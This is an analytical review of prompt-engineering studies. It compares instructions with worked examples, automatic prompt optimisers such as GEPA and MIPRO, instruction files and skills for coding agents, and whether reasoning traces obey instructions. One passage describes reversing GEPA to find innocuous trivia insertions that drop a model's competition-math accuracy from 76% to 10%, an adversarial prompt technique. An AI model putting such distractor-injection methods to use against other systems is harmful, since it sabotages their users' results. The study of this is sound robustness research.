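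The choice of examples mattered more than their number. With the untuned instruction, PaLM 2 scored 66.9% with either 3 or 20 random examples. On "web of lies", where the model has to track who accuses whom of lying, it scored 55.5% with the untuned instruction alone, 82.0% with ProTeGi's instruction and 97.5% with the untuned instruction plus searched examples. The searched examples repeat one pattern in every step, "[A] says [B] lies. So [A] tells the truth", and PaLM 2 copied it. ProTeGi's instruction described a similar procedure in words, but PaLM 2 followed it less reliably.

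On snarks, the sarcasm task, the best examples gave answers with no reasoning steps. Given these examples, PaLM 2 also answered directly, although the instruction in the same prompt was to "move forward in stages".

Tuning instructions also took more validation data than searching for examples. With only 5 or 10 validation questions per task, ProTeGi's instructions did no better than the untuned instruction, while searched examples did almost as well as they had with more questions. On MMLU, tuned instructions raised validation scores about as much as searched examples did, or more, but much of that improvement didn't carry over to the test questions.

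One discarded variant shows the trigger effect. APE normally begins by having a model write a task description from sample questions. Prompts with these descriptions averaged 56.7% on PaLM 2, below the 60.3% for "Let's think step by step". Wan and colleagues observed that the model often answered without any steps when the prompt described the task but didn't ask for reasoning.

### Examples hidden inside instructions

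Wan and colleagues found sample questions with answers, which they call "quasi-exemplars", inside many of the winning instructions. The searches were supposed to produce general advice, but some of them show real validation questions to the model that writes the instructions, and it sometimes copies those questions into the new instruction. One ProTeGi instruction kept the labels from an error report, with the correct answer next to PaLM 2's wrong prediction.

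That instruction was for hyperbaton, a task where the model picks which of two sentences has its adjectives in the right order. The instruction contains rules for ordering adjectives, followed by four solved questions. Wan and colleagues tested the rules and the solved questions separately. Their results, together with the score for the untuned instruction, form another grid.

| | No hidden examples | Hidden examples |
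|---|---|---|
| No rules | 55.5% | 80.5% |
| Rules | 71.0% | 84.5% |

Labelling this prompt "guidelines only" would attribute its whole 29-point gain to guidelines. The rules alone bring 15.5 points, and adding them to the examples brings only 4, which could be chance with 200 test questions. The rules are also poor, because a numbered list puts opinion before size and a mnemonic a few lines later puts size before opinion. Better rules might have helped more.

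Some of the tuned "instructions" consisted only of examples. The one for multistep arithmetic was a solved algebra problem, 2(x + 3) − 5 = 15, with a hint about how to begin. It scored 74.5%, compared with 38.0% for the untuned instruction.

Other studies of guidelines may have the same problem. LEAP and FGT both have a model write general rules after it has seen specific questions and their answers, which is how the examples got into ProTeGi's instructions. If some of their guidelines contain sample questions, the "guidelines only" condition also tests examples, and comparing it with worked examples will understate what examples contribute. To prevent this, researchers have to read the guidelines, delete any sample questions and run the test again, because leaving out the examples section of a prompt doesn't remove questions from the guidelines.

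### Searches that favor instructions

*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduces MIPRO, a search method that tunes instructions and examples together. MIPRO is for systems that call a model several times, for instance to write a search query and then answer from the documents found. It runs the system on training questions and saves the successful runs as candidate examples. It also has a model propose instructions, based on summaries of the data and the system. A statistical procedure then predicts which combinations of instructions and examples will score well, and each new combination tested improves the predictions.

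Opsahl-Ong and colleagues concluded from experiments on seven tasks that choosing examples is often essential for the largest gains, and that tuning both instructions and examples generally works best. They add that instructions matter more on tasks with conditional rules.

The strongest evidence for instructions comes from *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which tunes only the instruction. GEPA runs the current prompt on three training questions and records the model's reasoning, the score and any written feedback, such as which documents a search missed. A language model reads this record, diagnoses the errors and rewrites the instruction. If the new version does better on the same three questions, GEPA scores it on the full validation set and adds it to a pool of prompts.

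GEPA then chooses which prompt to revise next. It finds the prompts that score highest on each validation question and picks one of them at random, with better odds for those that lead on more questions. Many searches instead take the prompt with the best average score. Under GEPA's method, a prompt with a mediocre average can still be chosen if it solves problems that the others miss.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with MIPROv2, a later version of MIPRO, on six tasks. They gave both about the same number of trial runs. These are the scores for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini.

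| Task | Starting prompt | MIPROv2, instructions only | MIPROv2, both parts | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 38.0 | 38.0 | 58.0 | 69.0 |
| IFBench (obeying exact constraints) | 47.8 | 52.0 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 46.3 | 51.3 | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| PUPA (removing private details) | 78.6 | 91.9 | 83.4 | 94.5 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 49.3 | 48.7 | 51.3 | 59.3 |
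| LiveBench-Math | 58.2 | 61.0 | 61.8 | 64.1 |
| Average | 53.0 | 57.1 | 58.7 | 65.2 |

GEPA's average was 6.6 points above the joint search. On Qwen3 8B, a smaller open model, it led by 7.0 points. Its prompts were also much shorter, because most of a MIPROv2 prompt is examples. Instructions that GEPA tuned on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points without changes, so their benefit did not come only from wording that suited Qwen3 8B.

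AIME and LiveBench-Math are the tasks closest to the single-prompt reasoning in BBH, and both have small test sets. AIME has 30 problems, each run five times, so GEPA's 8-point lead is a difference of 12 answers out of 150. Its lead on LiveBench-Math is about three questions.

Agrawal and colleagues respond directly to the finding about hidden examples. They report that GEPA's prompts often explain in detail how to do the task, and the printed prompts support this, but some also contain sample questions. The instruction that GPT-4.1 Mini received for writing HotpotQA answers lists three questions with their correct answers, including what type of company Zipcar is ("car-sharing company"). It also has rules about length, such as giving a nickname alone rather than in a full sentence.

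HotpotQA accounts for more than two fifths of GEPA's total gain on GPT-4.1 Mini. Some of that gain may therefore come from hidden examples or from shorter answers that the marking program could match. The overall scores don't separate these effects from the benefit of better document searches.

### Why the results disagree

Agrawal and colleagues attribute the shift toward instructions mainly to newer models, which are better at following instructions and analysing their own errors, and also to GEPA's design. Their data support the design explanation more strongly. On GPT-4.1 Mini, with the same tasks and a similar budget, GEPA's instructions averaged 8.1 points more than MIPROv2's. Both conditions used the same model, so the model can't account for the difference.

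A further experiment on Qwen3 8B changed only GEPA's rule for choosing which prompt to revise. Across four tasks, GEPA averaged 61.3 with its own rule, 54.9 when it always revised the best prompt so far, and 54.0 with beam search, which keeps a small group of top prompts. MIPROv2's joint search averaged 55.1 on the same tasks, so GEPA's whole lead over MIPROv2 depended on its selection rule. ProTeGi, the best instruction search in Wan and colleagues' main comparison, uses beam search, so that comparison may have matched a fairly good way of choosing examples against a weaker way of writing instructions.

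Written feedback is probably not the main reason for GEPA's lead. Agrawal and colleagues gave similar feedback to two other optimisers, Trace and TextGrad, which averaged 56.3 and 59.1 on GPT-4.1 Mini.

The effect of examples also depends on the task. Tuning examples as well as instructions with MIPROv2 raised the score on HotpotQA by 20 points but lowered it on IFBench, HoVer and PUPA. On the five tasks other than HotpotQA, tuning instructions alone scored 2.2 points higher on average than tuning both. PUPA requires following rules about which details count as private, and IFBench requires obeying stated constraints, which fits Opsahl-Ong and colleagues' remark about conditional rules. Many BBH tasks instead require a fixed routine that an example can show in full.

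The starting prompts also differed. Wan and colleagues began with a phrase that was already good at eliciting step-by-step reasoning. GEPA began with prompts such as "Respond to the query", or a bare list of the inputs and outputs, so a better instruction could add a lot.

The evidence about stronger models is thin. *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (2025), a study of how models can help build an ontology (a structured map of concepts), reports gains that depended on whether people or MIPRO wrote the instructions. Instructions that people had expanded by hand raised F1 by 0.06 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 0.09 for the newer Sonnet 3.7. Instructions from MIPRO raised it by 0.44 for the older model, 0.24 for the newer one, and only 0.02 for the newer one in its reasoning mode, which had started from 0.76 and so had less room to improve. A proper test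 would run GEPA and an exemplar search on both old and new models, with the same tasks and starting prompts.

Developers have drawn different lessons from these results. *APEX* (2026) describes evolutionary search with written feedback, the family that includes GEPA, as the most effective approach. *promptolution* (2025), a software toolkit, can add examples after an instruction search finishes, and cites Wan and colleagues as evidence that even simple methods of selecting examples help.

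Newer studies that use both kinds of search don't always give them equal resources. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) tunes instructions with TextGrad and tunes both instructions and examples with MIPRO. TextGrad considers at most 15 training examples in each of its eight passes, while MIPRO can use up to 200, so a difference between their results could come from the amount of data. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) divides its data equally between training and validation, but its optimiser rewrites prompts from a list of failed questions, which is another way sample questions can end up in the instruction.

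### Easier to improve or more important to the model

These experiments measure how much a search can improve the instruction or the examples from a given starting point. A model may depend heavily on an instruction that no search can improve because the first version was already complete. A search has more room to improve the prompt when it starts with no examples or with the instruction "Respond to the query". To find out what the model relies on, researchers have to remove or falsify part of a finished prompt, as Wan and colleagues did with the adjective rules.

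The effects of instructions and examples are also hard to separate when the model writes its own examples. On the task of tracking seven swapped objects, PaLM 2 scored 36% with "Let's think step by step" and 38% with APE's version, "Let's follow a step-by-step process". After the mutation search added examples, the scores were 43% and 86% respectively. With examples from random search instead, they were 40% and 63.5%.

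This is probably because each instruction led PaLM 2 to write different solutions, and the search could choose examples only from those solutions. The winning examples restate who holds what before and after every swap. An instruction can therefore help by leading the model to write good examples, even if the model hardly uses the instruction's wording when it answers the test question.

A search also selects for anything that changes the score, whether or not it changes the reasoning. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's goal and used it to find harmless additions that would make GPT-5 Mini fail on AIME 2025. The resulting prompt had trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins scattered among the instructions. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its replies with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of a number.

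## Repeat tests on newer models and on agents

Many of the gains from worked examples were found in models that did badly without them, such as text-davinci-002. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether newer models still benefit.

The tests used four families of open models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters) and Meta's LLaMA3 (1 to 70 billion), and two older models, LLaMA2-7B and Qwen-7B. The questions were GSM8K's test set and 5,000 problems from MATH. Every prompt contained the instruction "Please reason step by step, and put your final answer within \boxed{}". \boxed{} is a typesetting command that draws a box around the answer.

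### A correct answer marked wrong

At first, prompts with eight worked examples scored higher than prompts with none. Cheng and colleagues traced the difference to the grading software. Two open-source testing frameworks, OpenCompass and Open-Instruct, take the last number in a reply to a GSM8K question as the answer.

In one problem, Marissa is hiking a 12-mile trail and wants to average 4 miles per hour, which gives her three hours. She walked 6 miles in the first two hours, so she has to cover the other 6 in one hour, at 6 miles per hour. The model reached this answer and put it in a box, but its reply continued after the box, and the program recorded 12 as the answer.

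Worked examples prevent this error because each solution ends with "So the answer is" and the boxed number, and a model that copies this ending writes no further numbers. When Cheng and colleagues changed the program to read the number in the box, the zero-shot prompt scored higher than all the prompts with examples. That comparison wasn't quite fair because they had corrected the marking only for the zero-shot prompt, but their later comparisons used the corrected program throughout.

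They also replaced parts of the examples with "xxx" while still using the old marking program. Accuracy fell when they masked the questions, and fell further when they masked the solutions but left the phrase "So the answer is". Masking that phrase as well lowered accuracy to the uncorrected zero-shot level. The phrase contains no mathematics but still raised the score, as one would expect if the examples worked mainly through format.

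### What eight examples add once the marking is right

With the marking corrected, Cheng and colleagues tested seven ways of choosing eight examples for each prompt. Some methods picked examples at random, and others picked similar questions, a varied set or solutions with many steps. Strong models usually did about as well with these examples as without any, or slightly worse. On GSM8K, a few prompts with four or six examples scored higher than the prompt without examples, but only by about 0.2 points, or three questions. On MATH, nearly all the prompts with examples did worse than the zero-shot prompt.

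Examples still clearly improved the scores of weak and old models (LLaMA3.2-1B, LLaMA2-7B and Qwen-7B), but LLaMA3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B did best without them. Size alone doesn't determine whether examples help, since Qwen2.5-1.5B is newer but much smaller than the two 7-billion-parameter models that benefited. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models were trained on so many written solutions that they can already produce them without examples.

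They attribute the weak models' gains to better reasoning because they had corrected the marking. Some of the gain could still come from formatting if weak models often left out the box that the corrected marking program looks for.

Ordinary examples may be too simple to teach a strong model anything, so Cheng and colleagues tried solutions written by two more capable models, Qwen2.5-Max and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In its solution to a problem about a 360-piece puzzle, R1 begins "Okay, let's see" and rereads part of the question to check it before working out that the puzzle takes one hour. These examples generally did better than the ordinary ones, and with six from Qwen2.5-Max, Qwen2.5-72B scored higher on MATH than it did zero-shot. But the examples didn't consistently improve on zero-shot prompts, and the models given them didn't imitate R1's self-checking.

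### Examples with half the words missing

Cheng and colleagues then damaged the solutions in the examples by replacing half of the tokens (words or pieces of words) with "XXX", shuffling all the words, or replacing every word with "XXX". They tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 with damaged versions of both ordinary examples and examples from R1 and Qwen2.5-Max.

In most cases, accuracy hardly changed. Qwen2.5-72B sometimes did slightly better with half the tokens missing from the examples than with intact examples. Older models such as text-davinci-002 were much more sensitive to damaged examples.

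In Cheng and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, adding examples changed many of LLaMA3.1-8B's answers but helped about as often as it hurt. The model got 91 questions wrong both with and without examples, another 92 wrong only without them, and another 91 wrong only with them. It always chose the most probable next word, so random sampling can't explain why 183 answers switched between right and wrong. These results suggest that the model didn't ignore the examples, although the paper concludes that strong models tend to. LEAP's principles also helped GPT-3.5-turbo about as often as they hurt it.

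The study didn't test the other half of its conclusion, that models rely on the instructions. Every condition asked the model to reason step by step. Each example also repeated this request after its question, so a prompt with eight examples contained it nine times, even when every word of the solutions was replaced with "XXX". The results would look the same if Qwen2.5 wrote out its steps on any mathematics problem without being told to. Testing this would require a prompt that asks for a boxed answer but not for steps. The study also provides little evidence about guidelines, because its one instruction gives no advice on how to solve problems.

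### Reasoning models

*Reasoning models* write at length before they answer, and they usually learn to do so through reinforcement learning. For example, DeepSeek's developers started R1's training on thousands of samples of conversational reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

Worked examples can make these models perform worse. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes tests on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The prompts contained long worked solutions to related problems.

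| Test | Drop with one example | Drop with three examples |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | about 6–16% | up to 35% |
| GPQA Diamond | 1–5% | 4–8% |

The smallest AIME drop is only about two problems, but a loss of 35% is about ten. The experimenters had selected examples that should help with each problem, so unrelated examples can't explain the drops. Some of the models had learned from R1's own solutions, which were in the same style as the examples, so an unfamiliar style of reasoning can't fully explain the drops either.

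*Challenges in Ensuring AI Safety in DeepSeek-R1 Models* (2025) advises R1 users to avoid few-shot prompts on complex tasks, but still recommends explicit instructions, including templates that list the steps to follow.

But R1 can benefit from examples on other kinds of tasks. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it sorted Amazon reviews into five levels of sentiment with 76.77% accuracy without examples and 91.29% with 30. The examples probably helped because the border between neighboring levels is a convention that R1 has to infer from labelled cases, as with the "ambiguous" pronouns in BBH.

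### Instruction files for coding agents

An *agent* is a model that can use tools to run commands, read files and edit them over many steps. Developers often write guidance for coding agents in a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. More than 60,000 public code repositories have such a file, usually with an overview of the project and instructions for building and testing it.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measured whether these files help agents complete real programming tasks. It used 300 tasks from SWE-bench, an established test built from bug reports in popular Python projects, and 138 new tasks from 12 less familiar projects whose developers had written their own instruction files. Popular projects alone are a poor test because a model may know them from training.

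The study used four combinations of agent and model: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3. Each combination attempted every task once without a file, once with a file that a model had generated from the project, and, on the new tasks, once with the developers' file. A task counted as solved only if the resulting code passed all the task's tests. The table shows the average changes compared with no file.

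| Instruction file | Success rate | Steps per task | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written, SWE-bench | −0.5 points | +2.5 | +20% |
| Model-written, new tasks | −2 points | +3.9 | +23% |
| Developer-written, new tasks | +2.4 points | +3.3 | about +19% |

None of the changes in success rate is statistically significant, but the extra cost is consistent. On the new tasks, developers' files did better than model-written ones by about 4.4 points (p = 0.038). This was one of four comparisons, and it wouldn't be significant after the usual correction for multiple tests. The introduction gives the gap as 7%, which may be a relative figure.

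The agents did follow the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when the file didn't. This exaggerates the files' effect, because the projects that mention uv are the ones that use it. But on the same tasks, agents also ran more tests, searched more files and used more project-specific tools with a file than without one. GPT-5.2 also wrote 14% to 22% more reasoning when it had a file.

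This extra work didn't lead to more solved tasks. Project overviews, which appear in most of the files, didn't help agents find the relevant code any sooner. GPT-5.1 mini spent steps searching for the instruction file and rereading it, although its prompt already contained the text. Files written by stronger models were no better overall. They raised the success rates of weaker agents by about 2 points on SWE-bench and lowered them by about 3 on the new tasks.

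A smaller experiment had a similar result. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared no guidance, the full AGENTS.md text in the prompt, and a set of topic pages that the agent could open when needed. Under each condition, Claude Code attempted 15 tasks and Codex attempted 17, three times per task.

| Guidance | Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
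| Full AGENTS.md | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Topic pages on demand | 55.6% | 52.9% |

The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. By Khatri's simulation, it would detect a 30-point improvement only 57% of the time, and reliably detecting 10 points would take 120 to 200 tasks. His analysis of the failures is more informative. In several cases where the code failed only a few tests, the agent already had the facts it needed but made a design or programming mistake. On one task, it was supposed to refresh a login token before it expired but wrote code that tried again after a failure, a mistake that a general description of the project wouldn't have prevented.

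The file for one of the three projects did give agents a usable warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the file, 2.44 times with the file in its prompt, and 1.67 times with the topic pages. Average working time fell from 2,689 seconds to between 2,030 and 2,070. The time saved could be chance because there were only five tasks, but the drop in full test runs is consistent with the warning. Codex worked no faster with either kind of guidance. According to Khatri's summary, Lulla and colleagues (2026) also found that such files made agents faster and their output shorter.

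A file's effect may also be hard to see because the same task can be harder for one agent than another. Guidance can't change the result on a task that an agent always solves or always fails. Of the 15 tasks both agents attempted, six had mixed results for one agent but not the other. A set of tasks chosen to be moderately hard for Codex could therefore fail to show an effect on Claude Code.

### Skill documents

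An AGENTS.md file gives agents guidance for a whole project. A *skill* is a package of guidance for one type of task, which an agent can load when needed. Every skill has a document with written instructions, and many also have scripts, templates, reference files or worked examples.

Skills look far more useful than project files in Li, Liu and colleagues' *SkillsBench* (2026). The benchmark has 87 tasks, each with a set of curated skills, in eight fields, including natural science, finance and cybersecurity. Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, the average pass rate was 33.9% without skills and 50.5% with them. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

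Strong models benefited too, unlike in the tests of worked examples on school mathematics. GPT-5.5 improved from 46.8% to 66.5% in Codex, while the weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, gained only 4.1 points. The gain also depended on the agent program running the model. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Claude Code but 11.1 in OpenHands.

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Skills-Bench*, found almost no benefit from 98 public skills for software engineering. They had a model write ten programming tasks for each skill and ran every task with and without the skill, under four combinations of model and agent. The average share of checks passed was 76.6% without the skills and 76.9% with them.

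Two models appear in both benchmarks, so differences between models can't explain the disagreement.

| Model | Gain in SkillsBench | Gain in SWE-Skills-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | +11.5 | +0.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +20.6 | −0.3 in Codex, +0.6 in Claude Code |

The choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference. Li and colleagues' reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, so their average gain of 16.6 points overstates the gain to expect on tasks in general. Their tasks also came from fields where models probably lack specialist procedures. The gain was 28.8 points in natural science, 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics. Han and colleagues tested only software engineering, where models already have a lot of knowledge. They also gave the agent detailed success criteria both with and without the skill, which may have reduced the skill's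 benefit.

The SkillsBench gains come from more than written rules. In the ten tasks where skills helped most, Li and colleagues found that the skills supplied ready-made scripts, details about quirks of particular data sources, and exact requirements for output files. An agent can run a working script without following a written method, and knowing the file requirements can raise its score just by correcting the output format. The benchmark doesn't measure the effect of each ingredient separately, and it has no control with irrelevant text of the same length.

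Han and colleagues classified four of their 98 skills as significantly helpful and two as significantly harmful. At their 5% threshold, chance alone could produce nearly that many significant results. Chance is a less likely explanation for the most helpful skill, which covers Viper, a programming library for reading configuration settings. That skill raised the share of checks passed from 59.6% to 77.3%, with gains in all four combinations of model and agent. Without it, the agent wrote its own code in half of the runs instead of adding the expected library.

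The most harmful skill, which covered a style of Python programming, lowered the share by 17 points. In harmful cases, agents copied a skill's templates even when they conflicted with the task's explicit instructions, for example by putting required files in the wrong place. A template is closer to an example than to a rule, and in some of the earlier experiments models had also followed examples over instructions.

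In SkillsBench, tasks with compact skills gained 19.0 points and tasks with standard-length skills gained 21.5, while tasks with the most comprehensive documentation gained only 0.7. However, the skills belonged to different tasks, so the tasks with long documents may have been harder to improve. A fair test would vary the length of the guidance on the same task.

Li and colleagues also had three agents write their own skills before solving the tasks.

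| Agent and model | Curated skills | Self-written skills |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | +18.2 | −8.1 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | +19.7 | −11.3 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | +24.8 | −11.5 |

This agrees in direction with Gloaguen and colleagues' result that developers' files did somewhat better than model-written ones. But bad advice was only one cause of the losses. Some agents never opened the skills they had written, and some put effort into writing them that they could have put into the task. A model that writes its own guidance also has no new information to add, whereas an expert can add facts from experience. LEAP and FGT at least gave the model solved questions or known answers to learn from.

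### Where examples still help

Examples can show a convention more precisely than a rule can. In *How well do Large Language Models Recognize Instructional Moves?*, Vanacore and Kizilcec (2025) had six models label what teachers were doing in transcripts of mathematics lessons. The categories included "restating", or repeating a student's words, and "revoicing", or putting the student's idea into academic language.

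All the models received the category definitions from the manual that human experts had used. The fullest prompt also included every example in the manual, 3 to 13 per category. The scores below are Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the experts, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Model | Definitions only | Definitions and all examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.48 | 0.58 |
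| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| o3 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

Four of the six models clearly improved with examples, even though they already had the definitions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 are both reasoning models, but one gained the most of the six and the other gained nothing, so reasoning training doesn't determine whether examples help.

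Fox, Robles and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment*, also found gains from adding examples to an expert guide. Two AI tools sorted mathematics exercises by how much thinking they demand from students. Google's Gemini improved from 58% to 67% correct, and Coteach, a tool for teachers, from 50% to 75%. There were only 12 exercises, so Gemini gained one correct answer and Coteach gained three. An update to Gemini a few weeks earlier had changed six of its answers without changing how many were correct.

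In *Show and Tell*, Bohr (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a small program for analysing data files, 40 times with each of four prompts. The instructions asked for minimal code, with lines such as "Write the minimum code that works." The examples were two short functions in that style. Nearly all the programs passed a simple test, which makes style easier to measure, so the main result is their average length in tokens.

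| | No examples | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 2,560 | 2,036 |
| Instructions | 1,113 | 759 |

The instructions shortened the program by 1,447 tokens without examples and 1,277 with them. The examples shortened it by 524 tokens without instructions and 354 with them. The two reductions therefore overlap by 170 tokens, though Bohr describes them as additive. However, the examples cut the length by a larger percentage when the prompt also had instructions (32% instead of 20%).

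The examples also affected features of the code that the instructions did not cover. Gemini averaged 4.4 functions per file when given only the examples, compared with 3.2 when given neither examples nor instructions. With only the instructions it averaged 2.0, probably because it interpreted "minimum code" as fewer functions. The two short samples did not specify which of their features to copy, whereas the written rule directly addressed length.

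Bohr then asked for a revision to improve readability, maintainability and error handling. Programs grew by 266 tokens with neither instructions nor examples, 268 with examples only, 175 with instructions only and 126 with both. He concludes that instructions keep restraining length as code grows, while examples don't. But the programs written under instructions started much shorter and grew by a larger percentage, 16% to 17% compared with 10% for the control. They were still the shortest after revision, so the instructions did have a lasting effect on length. The experiment covers just one model and one program.

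A worked example can improve the wording of a model's reply without improving the decision behind it. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models as air traffic controllers. The models replied to a real pilot's radio messages from a flight around San Francisco Bay, and some prompts included the full transcript of a different flight as a worked example.

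The transcript made replies more like the real controller's for eight of the nine models. The average score on ROUGE-L, which measures shared words in the same order on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.016. The gain was small but too consistent to be likely by chance (p = 0.008). GPT-5.5 also rated the quality of replies from 1 to 5, and the average rating rose by 0.036 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.55). It rated only the replies closest to the real controller's in each condition, so the ratings might not reflect an improvement among the worse ones.

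Ghazanfari and colleagues also compared five prompts with increasing amounts of instruction. With the transcript included, the three lightest prompts all scored about 0.24 on ROUGE-L, while the most heavily scripted one scored 0.159. That prompt added sample exchanges as well as prohibitions, so the lower score can't be attributed to rules alone. With it, models tended to answer "Roger" when the pilot needed an actual instruction, and each "Roger" in the conversation made another more likely. When the researchers replaced the models' earlier replies with the real controller's, the score rose to 0.224.

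Across all conditions, the models averaged about 4.1 out of 5 for using aircraft call signs properly and for being concise, but only 2.1 for giving the correct instruction. A human expert who rated some of the same replies was more lenient but also scored correctness lowest. The correct instruction often depends on other aircraft, current weather and the flight's position, which neither the rules nor the sample transcript included.

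## Whether instructions can shape the reasoning trace itself

Most of the experiments so far scored a model's final output, such as an answer, a program or a radio message. A reasoning model writes a trace first, and instructions can apply to that text too. If a prompt says to reason in French, a correct answer doesn't show whether the model did. Several groups have scored the traces themselves, partly for this reason and partly because people who oversee models read them.

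### Compliance in traces and in answers

Kwon, Zhu and colleagues' *ReasonIF* (2025) pairs 300 questions, from school arithmetic to graduate-level science, with instructions that a program can check. The six types of instruction are to reason only in a given language, stay under a word limit, end with a fixed disclaimer, use the JSON data format, write only in capitals, or use no commas. The program gives each trace 1 if it complies and 0 if it doesn't, whether or not the answer is right.

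For comparison, the same models answered the same questions but had to write out their reasoning in the answer and follow the same instructions there. On average, six open models complied in 57.3% of answers and 15.6% of traces. The best of them, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, complied in 78.7% of answers and 25.0% of traces. None of the six ever wrote a trace in capitals or JSON, though GPT-OSS-120B used JSON in 75% of answers when told to.

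Some of the 15.6% is probably coincidence. Of the 52 language instructions, 14 specify English, which most models would use anyway for a question in English. GPT-OSS-120B meets the word limit 20% of the time without any instruction. If that model ignored every instruction, it would still comply on about 25 of the 300 questions, or 8%.

The models might also fail because they don't know which part of their output counts as reasoning. Kwon and colleagues tested this on three models by naming the markers that enclose the trace, and compliance hardly changed. They also report that models comply less on harder questions, but each model's correlation is based on only five sets of questions. Adjusting for trace length reduced the correlation from 0.86 to 0.34 for the large Qwen3 model and from 0.39 to 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1.

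CoT-Control, a benchmark by Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026), has a similar design. It instructs the model to add something to the trace, leave something out or change the style. According to the summary in *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026), models readily followed such instructions in their answers but mostly failed to in their traces, and larger models did better.

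### Size and training

The benefit of size is less clear in other tests. In *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026) scored six small models on IFEval, a set of checkable instructions, such as to include a certain keyword.

| Model | Compliance in traces | Compliance in answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 34% | 70% |
| Qwen3 4B | 36% | 85% |
| Qwen3 8B | 39% | 87% |
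| Qwen3 14B | 38% | 90% |
| Phi 4 3.8B | 39% | 58% |
| Phi 4 14B | 42% | 92% |

The largest Qwen3 model scored 20 points higher than the smallest at following instructions in its answers, but only 4 points higher in its reasoning traces. IFEval's instructions were written for final answers, so part of the gap may arise because models apply them only to those answers.

Van Deventer and colleagues tested twelve larger models on eight tasks from ReasonIF and CoT-Control. They gave partial credit, for example for the share of sentences that begin with a required word. Averaged over the eight tasks, Qwen3-32B scored about 5%, while the newer and slightly smaller Qwen3.6-27B scored 33%. Kimi-K2-Thinking, with about a trillion parameters, scored 17%, and GLM-5.2 scored 52%. Differences in training therefore seem to matter at least as much as size.

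Better compliance on one kind of task doesn't carry over to every other kind. Qwen3.6-27B scored 96% for reasoning in Spanish and 75% for reasoning in capitals, but 0% for leaving out a given word and 3% for avoiding "I" and other first-person words. Across the twelve models, scores on tasks that require adding something or changing style had an average correlation of 0.61 with each other, but −0.29 with scores on the two tasks that require leaving something out. A trace that quotes the rule against a word breaks that rule, which may explain some of the zeros.

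Further training on examples of compliant traces can raise the scores but lower accuracy. Kwon and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on 238 such examples, and its compliance rose from 11% to 27% while its accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. With 715 more examples, compliance reached 44% and accuracy fell to 68%. In Puerto and colleagues' experiments, the version of Qwen3 8B that complied best in its traces rose from 39% to 76% on IFEval, but its accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 41% to 17%. Both groups used small training sets and suspect overfitting, so larger and more varied sets might reduce accuracy less.

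Kwon and colleagues suggest that models rarely comply because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers and developers pay little attention to what the trace looks like. Models improve after a few hundred examples, which fits that explanation better than a fixed inability to control the trace.

### When an instruction registers but the model doesn't follow it

In one ReasonIF example, the prompt instructs DeepSeek-R1 to add 10 and 5 and to reason in fewer than five words. R1's trace begins by restating this limit, which alone takes more than five words. The instruction clearly affected the trace, but R1 didn't follow it.

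An instruction *registers* if it changes the model's predictions in the intended direction. The model *follows* the instruction only if the change is large enough to show in the text it writes. Someone who reads only the output can't tell whether an unfollowed instruction registered weakly or had no effect.

Van Deventer and colleagues looked for this difference in the probabilities that Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B assign to each next token. They used four tasks where a program can judge individual tokens: writing in capital letters, writing in "leetspeak" (such as "3" for "e"), starting every sentence with a required word, and numbering the sentences. They located the point where each failed trace first broke the rule, then compared the model's predictions there with and without the instruction.

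Nearly all the failures began with the first word of the trace. The instruction raised the probability of a compliant first token for both models on all four tasks, but the combined probability of all compliant tokens still averaged less than 0.25% in every case.

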